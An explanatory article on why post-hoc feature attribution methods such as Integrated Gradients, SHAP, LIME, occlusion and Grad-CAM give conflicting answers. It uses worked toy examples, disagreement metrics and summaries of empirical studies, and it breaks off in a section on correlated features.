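# Why post-hoc explanation methods give conflicting answers

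## Post-hoc explanations and how the main methods compute them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour, computed after training and without changing the model. Many of these explanations come from attribution methods, which take a model and one input and give each feature of the input a number for its part in the prediction. For a loan application, the features are entries such as income and repayment history. For an X-ray, they are pixels or regions, and software usually draws the numbers over the image as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree about the same prediction.

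A small loan model can produce such a conflict. Its score is the smaller of two ratings, one for income and one for repayment history. An applicant with 2 for income and 6 for history scores 2, and the lender turns her down. The loan officer runs two popular tools, both set to compare her with an applicant who has zero on both ratings. Integrated Gradients attributes both points of the score to income and none to history, while SHAP attributes one point to each. Both tools are working correctly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to show that the two calculations can give different results, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either one.

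People who build models want attributions mainly to find faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but should not influence the decision, is called spurious. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the medical example of a watermark on an X-ray that a network might use to predict disease. Attributions can also expose engineering mistakes. Sundararajan and colleagues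 noticed that a chemistry network gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine its atom and atom-pair features.

Other users need to justify a decision or decide whether to accept one. A retina specialist who sees which area of an eye photograph raised the predicted disease grade can compare that area with the lesions she sees herself. The rejected applicant wants recourse, a change she can make to her own input that would change the model's decision, so she wants to know whether a better credit score would lower her predicted risk of default.

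### Post-hoc, local, and the alternatives

The lender could instead use a model that people can read directly, usually a linear model, a short decision list or a rule set. The literature calls such models inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out that no separate explanation of such a model can improve on the model itself. The toy loan model is a good test case because its whole rule fits in a sentence. But Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to follow even a linear model if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to each prediction.

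Post-hoc methods explain models that nobody can read, such as deep networks and large ensembles of decision trees. They are appealing because the owner doesn't have to change the model. Class Activation Mapping, an older way of drawing saliency maps, works only on image networks with one particular arrangement of final layers, so the owner of any other network has to rebuild and retrain it. In the comparison in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the rebuilt network's first guess was wrong on 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original. The paper's own method, Grad-CAM, runs on the original network.

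A second distinction is between local explanations, which explain one prediction, and global explanations, which summarise the whole model. A feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may play no part in the prediction for one of them, and the reverse also happens. Among global methods, SAGE measures how much each feature contributes to the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset, while Ribeiro and colleagues select a handful of representative predictions and show the explanation of each. All the methods described below are local.

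### Baselines and value functions

An attribution compares the input with a baseline, which can be a single input or a distribution of inputs. For the loan, the baseline could be an applicant with zero on both ratings, or all past applicants. For an image, it is often a black picture. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal of its own and gives a model score near zero. For text, they replace the numbers that encode each word with a vector of zeros.

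Some methods also need to know what the model would output if only some of the features were known. A model cannot run on half an application, so the method has to fill the gap, and the rule for filling it is the value function. Write $f$ for the model's output, $x$ for the input, $S$ for the set of features that count as present and $v(S)$ for the output assigned to that set. Sarpong and Commey list the usual rules:

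- Single reference: take the missing features from one baseline $x'$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.
- Marginal (or interventional): take them from many baseline inputs in turn and average the outputs, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})]$.
- Conditional: average the output over inputs that share the known values, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

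Suppose the officer knows only the applicant's income. The marginal rule fills in the missing repayment history with those of all past applicants, while the conditional rule uses only those of past applicants with the same income. The two rules give the same result when the features are independent. Otherwise, the choice of rule can change the explanation.

### Methods that use gradients

**Gradient.** The simplest attribution is the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

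$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient method scores each feature by the rate at which the output would rise for a very small increase in that feature, with everything else fixed. The program runs the input through the model once, then calculates backwards to the input, as in training but without updating the model's weights. The loan applicant gets 1 for income and 0 for history, because a slightly higher income would raise the smaller rating and a slightly better history would not. Image software often shows only the size of the rate, without its sign. The method needs no baseline, but it needs a model with gradients and access to them, which rules out decision trees and models behind a service that returns only predictions.

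**Gradient times input.** Multiplying each slope by the feature's own value gives

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input computes the same gradient, then multiplies it by the feature's value. In a linear model, this gives the coefficient times the value, which practitioners have long inspected when debugging a prediction. In any other model, it estimates how much the output would drop if the feature were set to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant, so zero is an implicit baseline. With this method, the applicant's two attributions are now 2 and 0.

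**SmoothGrad.** This method averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The program adds random Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to every feature, computes the gradient, and averages the results over many repetitions. This gives the average slope over a neighbourhood whose size the user sets through $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, income is still the smaller rating in about 92% of the noisy copies of the loan application, so income gets 0.92 and history 0.08. Bilodeau and colleagues average the signed slopes, as here. Sarpong and Commey give a version that averages their absolute values, which measures how strongly the output responds but not in which direction.

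**Integrated Gradients.** Here the program collects slopes along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients draws a straight line from baseline to input and computes the gradient at evenly spaced points along it. For each feature, it averages the slopes and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The result is the part of the total change in output that comes through that feature as all features move together. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the exact integral in most of their networks, though a translation system took 100 to 1,000. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 6), income is the smaller rating at every step, so the average slope is 1 for income and 0 for history. Multiplying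 these by the changes of 2 and 6 gives 2 for income and 0 for history, the first of the loan officer's two answers. Like the other methods in this group, integrated gradients requires access to gradients.

### Methods that remove features

These methods need only the ability to run the model on altered inputs and read the result, so they work on any model.

**Occlusion.** The program replaces one part of the input, $p$, with a reference value and records the fall in the output:

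$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion measures how much a model's output falls when one part of the input is removed and everything else stays the same. For example, if setting either the applicant's income or her history alone to zero lowers her score from 2 to 0, each feature gets a value of 2. On an image, occlusion slides a blank patch across the picture and measures the fall in output at each position. These measurements form the saliency map.

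**LIME.** The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a small linear model that imitates the real one in the neighbourhood of the input, and the coefficients of the small model are the attributions. The input first has to be cut into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. A mask $z$ of ones and zeros records which pieces are present. The program draws random masks, builds the altered input $x_z$ for each (dropping words or greying out patches), runs the model on it, and then solves

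$$\min_w \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - w\cdot z\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

with at most $K$ non-zero weights, where $D$ is a distance and the kernel $\pi_x$ makes altered inputs count for less the further they lie from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $K$ pieces with a standard selection procedure (the lasso) and then fit the weights by least squares. With 5,000 samples, a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop; an image network took about ten minutes. A weight is the amount by which the small model's output changes when the piece goes from absent to present. For the loan, with "absent" meaning a rating of zero and equal weight on all four possible masks, the best fit is 2/3 for each feature.

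**Shapley values and SHAP.** The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players has earned together. The features take the place of the players and the model's output that of the earnings. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

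The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features already present. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ when all features are added in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible orders. The loan example has two features, so there are two orders. If the applicant's income is added first, the score stays at 0 because history is still at its baseline of zero, and adding history then raises the score by 2. If history is added first, income adds the 2 instead. Each feature's average contribution is 1, which is the loan officer's second answer.

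Lundberg and Lee define SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values as Shapley values whose value function is the model's expected output given the known features. A SHAP value is thus the average change in the expected output when one feature's value becomes known. For a linear model with independent features, it reduces to $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the conditional rule, but their experiments use the marginal rule because it is easier to compute. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the most common software also uses the marginal rule.

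The exact sum covers every subset of features, $2^d$ of them, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP gets round this with a regression on masks like LIME's, but with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and all masks included, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values; in practice the program samples some of the masks. For tree ensembles a separate algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the values without sampling. All versions except one form of TreeSHAP, which reads its averages off the trees, need a set of baseline inputs.

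### Methods for image networks

Two other methods use the internal layers of a convolutional network, long the standard network for images. These layers apply many small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs.

**Grad-CAM** measures how much each feature map in a late layer matters for a class $c$, then adds the maps up:

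$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's raw score for the class, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map with $Z$ cells, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The program runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer's feature maps, and averages that gradient over each map to get the map's weight $\alpha_k^c$. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative cells to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to things like object parts and its grid still records where those parts are. They drop negative cells because these are likely evidence for other classes. The grid is only 14 by 14 in the networks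 they used, so the map shows regions but no fine detail. A bright cell over an X-ray's watermark would mean that the filters active there, on balance, raise the disease score. The method needs access to the network's internal maps and gradients, but no baseline.

**Guided Backpropagation** is a gradient calculation with an altered backward pass. Many networks apply ReLU at each internal unit. If $a$ is the value that entered such a unit on the way forward and $g$ the gradient that reaches it on the way back, ordinary backpropagation passes on $g$ when $a > 0$ and zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation adds a condition:

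$$g_{\text{passed on}} = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[a > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The program applies this rule at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels and draws what arrives there. Because the rule throws away every negative gradient it meets, the number at a pixel is no longer the slope of the score. It measures the influence that reaches the pixel through units that were active and whose backward signal was positive. The picture is sharp where Grad-CAM's is coarse, and Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the two, cell by cell, into a combined map called Guided Grad-CAM.

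### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if its numbers always add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline (its average output, if the baseline is a distribution $\mu$):

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

In the loan example, the output changes by 2. The Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributions each add up to 2, whereas the occlusion numbers add up to 4 and the LIME weights to 4/3. *Completeness* lets a user read each attribution as a share of the change in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) says it gives "a complete accounting" of that change. In one molecule that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, for example, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs -3%. Completeness matters most when the score itself is the product, as with an insurance premium.

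A model without interactions between features is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, for every such model, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. Later sections use this definition. Other papers call a method linear if its attributions for a weighted combination of two models are the same weighted combination of its attributions for each model.

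| Method | What the user must supply | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradients | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | gradients | for linear models | yes |
| SmoothGrad | gradients, noise width | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients, baseline | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | replacement value, patch size | no | yes, for single features |
| LIME | pieces, perturbed samples, kernel, limit $K$ | not in general | not in general |
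| SHAP | baseline inputs, value function | yes | yes, with the marginal rule |
| Grad-CAM | internal maps and gradients | no | does not apply |
| Guided Backpropagation | network with ReLU units | no | no |

The entries on completeness largely follow Sarpong and Commey. Bilodeau and colleagues prove both completeness and linearity for Integrated Gradients and for SHAP with the marginal value function. With the conditional value function, SHAP stays complete but can lose linearity, because knowing an applicant's income also changes what one expects her history to be. Most of the other entries on linearity follow directly from the formulas. For example, the slope of a sum with respect to income is the slope of income's own function. LIME can fail linearity because it is limited to $K$ pieces, so whether it includes one feature can depend on the others. The definition doesn't apply to Grad-CAM,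 which scores cells of an internal grid rather than input features.

Bilodeau and colleagues report that the original claim of completeness for Integrated Gradients was too broad. They require the model either to have continuous gradients everywhere, or to have bounded slopes and a gradient at almost every point of the line. The loan model meets this condition for the applicant with ratings of 2 and 6, but not for an applicant with 4 and 4, because her two ratings are equal at every point of her line and the function has a kink where they are equal.

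Linearity and completeness together determine the attributions for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions. Linearity reduces the problem to one feature at a time, and completeness then assigns that feature the whole difference between its function's value and the expected value, so $\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. If the lender had added the ratings instead of taking the smaller one, Integrated Gradients and SHAP would both have given the applicant 2 for income and 6 for history. The smaller of two ratings is not such a sum, so the two properties determine only the total of the attributions.

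## Measuring how far two explanations disagree

The loan officer can easily compare the two explanations because the model has only two features. With twenty features, two explanations may share most of the important ones but differ on their order or on a feature's sign, so anyone comparing them must first decide which differences count. Krishna and colleagues, whom Sarpong and Commey credit with formalising the "disagreement problem", asked 25 data scientists who use explanations at work what they count as a conflict. Of these, 84% said they regularly ran into conflicting explanations. They saw a conflict when the top features differed, when the same features came in a different order, or when a feature's sign changed. Some cared mainly about particular features, such as salary and credit score, and saw a conflict when those swapped places. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into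 six measures of disagreement.

### Six measures of agreement

All six begin by ranking the features by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. Four of them compare only the top $k$ features of each explanation, and the user chooses $k$:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement is the fraction that they have in common and in the same position.
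- Sign agreement is the fraction that they have in common and with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the fraction that they have in common, in the same position and with the same sign.

If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features, $r$ is a feature's rank and $s$ its sign, signed rank agreement is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{\,i \in T_A \cap T_B : r_A(i) = r_B(i),\ s_A(i) = s_B(i)\,\}$$

and dropping one or both conditions gives the other three. The remaining two measures cover any set of $n$ features that the user cares about, which can be all of them:

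- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, $1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of all pairs of features that come in the same order in both explanations.

None of the six compares raw scores, because the methods produce them in different units. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for example, the SHAP values are in units of probability and the LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature, so a SHAP value of 0.1 and a LIME coefficient of 0.3 may describe the same effect. The paper compares sizes only after dividing each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions in its explanation.

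Suppose two methods explain one loan decision as follows.

| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Debt | -0.4 | 2 | -0.6 | 1 |
| Age | +0.3 | 3 | -0.2 | 4 |
| Tenure | +0.2 | 4 | +0.1 | 5 |
| Savings | -0.1 | 5 | +0.3 | 3 |

With $k = 3$, the top features are income, debt and age in A, and debt, income and savings in B. Income and debt are on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Each has the same sign in A as in B, so sign agreement is also 2/3. But they have swapped places, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. Over all five features, the squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. Seven of the ten pairs of features are in the same order in A and B, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.7.

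Someone could make these explanations look similar by reporting 0.7 or opposed by reporting 0. Feature agreement also changes with $k$, from 0 for $k = 1$ to 1 for $k = 2$ and 2/3 for $k = 3$. The most serious conflict in the table, that savings counted against the applicant in A and in her favour in B, doesn't affect any of the six numbers. Sign agreement with $k = 3$ leaves savings out because it is not among A's top three features. With $k = 5$, sign agreement falls to 3/5.

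Rank agreement also penalizes a feature that moves by one place as much as one that disappears from the list. Krishna and colleagues therefore tried a weighted version, which gives partial credit to a shared feature according to how far it has moved. The example scores 4/9 on this version instead of 0.

Each of these scores is easier to judge when compared with the average score for two random rankings. For $n$ features, that average is $k/n$ for feature agreement, $1/n$ for rank agreement, 0.5 for pairwise agreement and 0 for correlation. In the loan example, random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.6, so the observed 2/3 is hardly evidence of agreement.

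### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, Gradient, Gradient times Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used four datasets and six types of model.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | whether a defendant's risk score is high or low | 7 | logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees |
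| German Credit | whether a loan applicant is a high or low credit risk | 20 | the same four |
| AG News | the topic of a news text | words, about 44 per text | LSTM, a neural network for sequences |
| ImageNet, with test pictures from PASCAL VOC | the object in a photograph | regions or pixels | ResNet-18, a convolutional network |

Krishna and colleagues could use only LIME and KernelSHAP on tree models, because the other methods need gradients and tree models have none. Several of the methods draw random samples, and with too few samples even two runs of the same method will differ. Krishna and colleagues therefore raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, which took up to 2,000 per explanation on the tabular data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* checks for this more directly by comparing repeated runs of one method on the same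 input. It counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between those runs.

On the neural network for COMPAS, a tabular dataset, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures with $k = 5$. This is only weak evidence that the methods agree, because any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three, and random lists share 71% on average. Rank correlation, which has no such floor, varied widely. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, it was negative for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other.

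Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair did not agree with those in the other. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports the same split in explanations of brain-scan models. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input correlated at 0.96 or more in every configuration, while the plain gradient's correlation with either was near zero or negative, as low as -0.35. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input both scale the slope by the input, unlike the plain gradient, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the explanation is right. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only between methods that share choices such as the baseline and the value function.

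On news texts, Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same position in both explanations. The gradient methods agreed more with one another. Gradient and Gradient times Input, which disagreed strongly on the tabular data, had a feature agreement of 0.61 here, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

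On photographs, agreement was high between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, and low between gradient methods, which scored single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and even a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods did about as badly.

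Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. That is plausible, but they compared LIME and KernelSHAP only on regions and the gradient methods only on pixels, so the effect of the features can't be separated from the effect of the methods. Correlation over pixels is also a strict test. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, many of them in the background with scores close to zero, and the order of those scores can be mostly noise. Two saliency maps could therefore highlight the same dog and still have a low correlation.

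### Model complexity and the number of features

On both tabular datasets, the explanation methods disagreed about the neural networks about as much as, or more than, they did about logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues think that a more complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, as LIME does, and that its features are harder to disentangle, so different methods can go wrong in different ways. The evidence that disagreement generally increases with model complexity is thin, because it rests mainly on one comparison between two types of model. The random forest and the boosted trees showed similar levels of disagreement.

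The type of prediction may matter more. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared four ways of scoring the importance of database columns to a whole model. Most of the methods ranked the columns similarly when the model predicted a quantity, but agreed much less when it predicted a class. The type of prediction affected agreement more than the choice between two network architectures did. Removing one column at a time often gave nearly the same result as two much slower approximations of Shapley values. The fourth method, which learns a small set of columns that together suffice for the prediction, often distributed importance differently from the other three.

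It is unclear whether explanation methods disagree more when there are more features. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit's 20 features leave more room for different rankings than COMPAS's 7. Part of the drop in rank agreement is expected by chance, since random rankings have an average rank agreement of 1/7 with 7 features and 1/20 with 20. When they added two larger tabular datasets, one with 128 features, they found no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other methods on the largest dataset.

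### Newer measurements

Two more recent papers compare LIME with SHAP on credit data, where a lender would probably use both. On German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) finds that several versions of SHAP rank the same ten features highest, but only six of these are in LIME's top ten. Two random lists of ten from the dataset's 20 features would share five on average.

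*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranks features over a whole credit-risk dataset instead of for one applicant. SHAP and LIME share eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's first feature, whether the applicant owns a home, is eleventh under SHAP. On the eight shared features, Kendall's tau is 0.43. Tau is the fraction of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders, so they agree on 20 of the 28 pairs. With so few features, the result is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Changing the model altered the ranking less than changing the explanation method did. When the paper applied SHAP to five models, the average tau was 0.78.

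Medical text gives a lower figure. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares the top 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from five methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This is stricter than feature agreement, so the loan example would score 1/2 instead of 2/3. The average was 0.24 for an abstract on diseases of the nervous system, and the only token all five methods picked was "flap". For a general pathology abstract, the average was 0.17, no token was picked by all five, and the index for LIME and occlusion was only 0.04. The paper tested one abstract per category, so these figures show that severe disagreement occurs but not how common it is.

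### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of what people do when explanations conflict, with 13 participants from universities and 12 from companies. Of these 25, 20 had used explanation methods in their work. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions of the COMPAS network, judged how far each pair agreed, and said which explanation they would rely on if the two conflicted. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two explanations correlated best. Even so, 68% of the judgements were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". The judgements matched the measurements, in that everyone who compared Gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared Gradient with Integrated Gradients saw at least some disagreement.

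Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of the cases where they saw a conflict. Otherwise they tended to favour the same few methods, and chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts that involved it. They most often said they chose it because SHAP suits tabular data and because they knew it better. For Integrated Gradients, 86% of the reasons concerned the quality of its paper, which is a poor guide to whether the method has explained a particular prediction correctly.

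Others, more often those from universities, chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition can badly mislead users when the model itself is at fault. A correct explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" would look absurd, and a user who went by intuition might reject it for a more sensible-looking one that hid the problem. One participant gave a better answer, saying the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with some baseline individual or understand the model's behaviour near this input.

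Half of the respondents described making arbitrary choices to resolve such conflicts in their daily work, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Another 36% did not know how they resolved them or did not resolve them, and 14% said they would measure the quality of the explanations. These percentages could come from only 14 answers, split seven, five and two. The interviews and the online study had only 25 participants each, so the 84% who regularly met conflicts and the 86% who had no principled way to resolve them are rough figures for the profession. All the explanations in the online study also came from one network with seven features.

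## Why two methods give different answers for one prediction

In many of these conflicts, the two methods measure different things, so both numbers can be correct. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much two correct numbers can differ.

### One model, five answers

The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ and the input is (1, 2), so the output is 2. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

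- Gradient: the slope is $2x_1x_2$ for the first feature and $x_1^2$ for the second. At (1, 2) these are 4 and 1.
- Gradient times input: multiplying the slopes by the feature values 1 and 2 gives 4 and 2.
- Integrated Gradients: a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input, the point is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$ and the slopes are $4\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$. The average of $\alpha^2$ between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average slopes are 4/3 and 1/3. Multiplying them by the changes of 1 and 2 gives 4/3 and 2/3.
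- Shapley values: the output is 0 if either feature is at zero. The feature that comes first therefore adds nothing, and the one that comes second adds 2. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1.
- Occlusion: setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, so each gets 2.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | rise in output per unit, for a very small rise in the feature |
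| Gradient times input | 4 | 2 | estimated fall if the feature went to zero and the slope stayed constant |
| Integrated Gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | part of the change that comes through the feature as both grow together |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | average change when the feature switches from baseline to actual value |
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | fall in output when this feature alone goes to zero |

Anyone can check most of these meanings by running the model. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.42, close to the 0.4 that the gradient predicts. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 2, which matches the occlusion score. Gradient times input predicts a fall of 4, twice the actual fall. The Shapley value of 1 doesn't match the effect of any single change to the input, because it averages output changes of 0 and 2.

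SmoothGrad gives a different answer for each noise width. The average slope for $x_1$ stays at 4, but for $x_2$ it is the average of $x_1^2$ after noise is added to $x_1$, which is $1 + \sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 1$ the attributions are (4, 2), and with $\sigma = 2$ they are (4, 5), so doubling the noise width reverses the ranking.

### Dividing up an interaction

In the model $x_1^2 x_2$, neither feature raises the output from zero without the other, and the methods differ in how they assign that joint effect to the features. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to assign it. A pure effect is the change when a feature joins an otherwise empty input. A full effect is the change when it joins all the others, as in occlusion. A partial effect is the Shapley average of the changes when it joins each possible subset of the others. Here the pure effects of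 the two features are (0, 0), the full effects are (2, 2) and the partial effects are (1, 1).

A feature that affects a prediction only through an interaction can have a pure effect of zero. In one of the paper's examples, the model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or -1 with equal probability. The pure effect of $x_1$ is zero for every input because the positive and negative cases cancel, but its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among inputs with $x_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$. The GRANITE method looks for groups of inputs like this one, in which explanations agree.

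Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement to two choices: how a method treats interactions and how it fills in missing features. This is partly by definition, because they count two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ in one of these choices. Their scheme covers only methods that remove features, so it leaves out the plain gradient.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide an interaction differently because Integrated Gradients changes the features gradually, while the Shapley method changes each in a single jump. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the two by splitting each feature's change into equal steps, treating every step as a separate feature, and adding up the steps' Shapley values for each original feature. In the example, one step per feature gives (1, 1), and two steps give (7/6, 5/6). As the number of steps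 grows, the result approaches the Integrated Gradients answer of (4/3, 2/3).

Integrated Gradients changes inputs gradually, which makes sense for an income but very little sense for a yes-or-no answer. The choice of method also matters when the model uses only the sum of its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, which keeps the 5:1 ratio of the inputs, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. If the features are two sources of income, the Integrated Gradients answer is easier to defend. For photographs with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the network on darkened copies of the picture, while Shapley values require running it on patchworks of real and black pixels, which look less like anything in the training data.

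### Moving the baseline

Moving the baseline for $x_1^2 x_2$ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients attributions from (4/3, 2/3) to (0, 2), which reverses the ranking. On the line from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the first feature doesn't change, so it gets 0. The second feature changes by 2 with a constant slope of 1, so it gets 2. Shapley values and occlusion also become (0, 2), because the input now differs from the baseline only in the second feature. The plain gradient stays at (4, 1).

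The model's output is zero at both baselines, so both satisfy the usual advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero. The choice between them depends on the comparison the user wants to make. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who cannot change her age. If the baseline has the same age as she does, age gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions cover only the features that differ. They concede that this requires more work from the user and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another. In that case, they suggest averaging over many baselines.

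People who don't know they can choose a baseline get the software's default. Sarpong and Commey list all zeros, the population mean, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image among the common baselines. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel an attribution of zero, because the pixel is the same in the baseline and the image. If a black area of an X-ray is the evidence of disease, the explanation will leave it out.

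### When features are correlated

Two explanations can conflict even if both carry the name SHAP. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and ignores the second feature. Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The marginal and conditional value functions then assign these outputs:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
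|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

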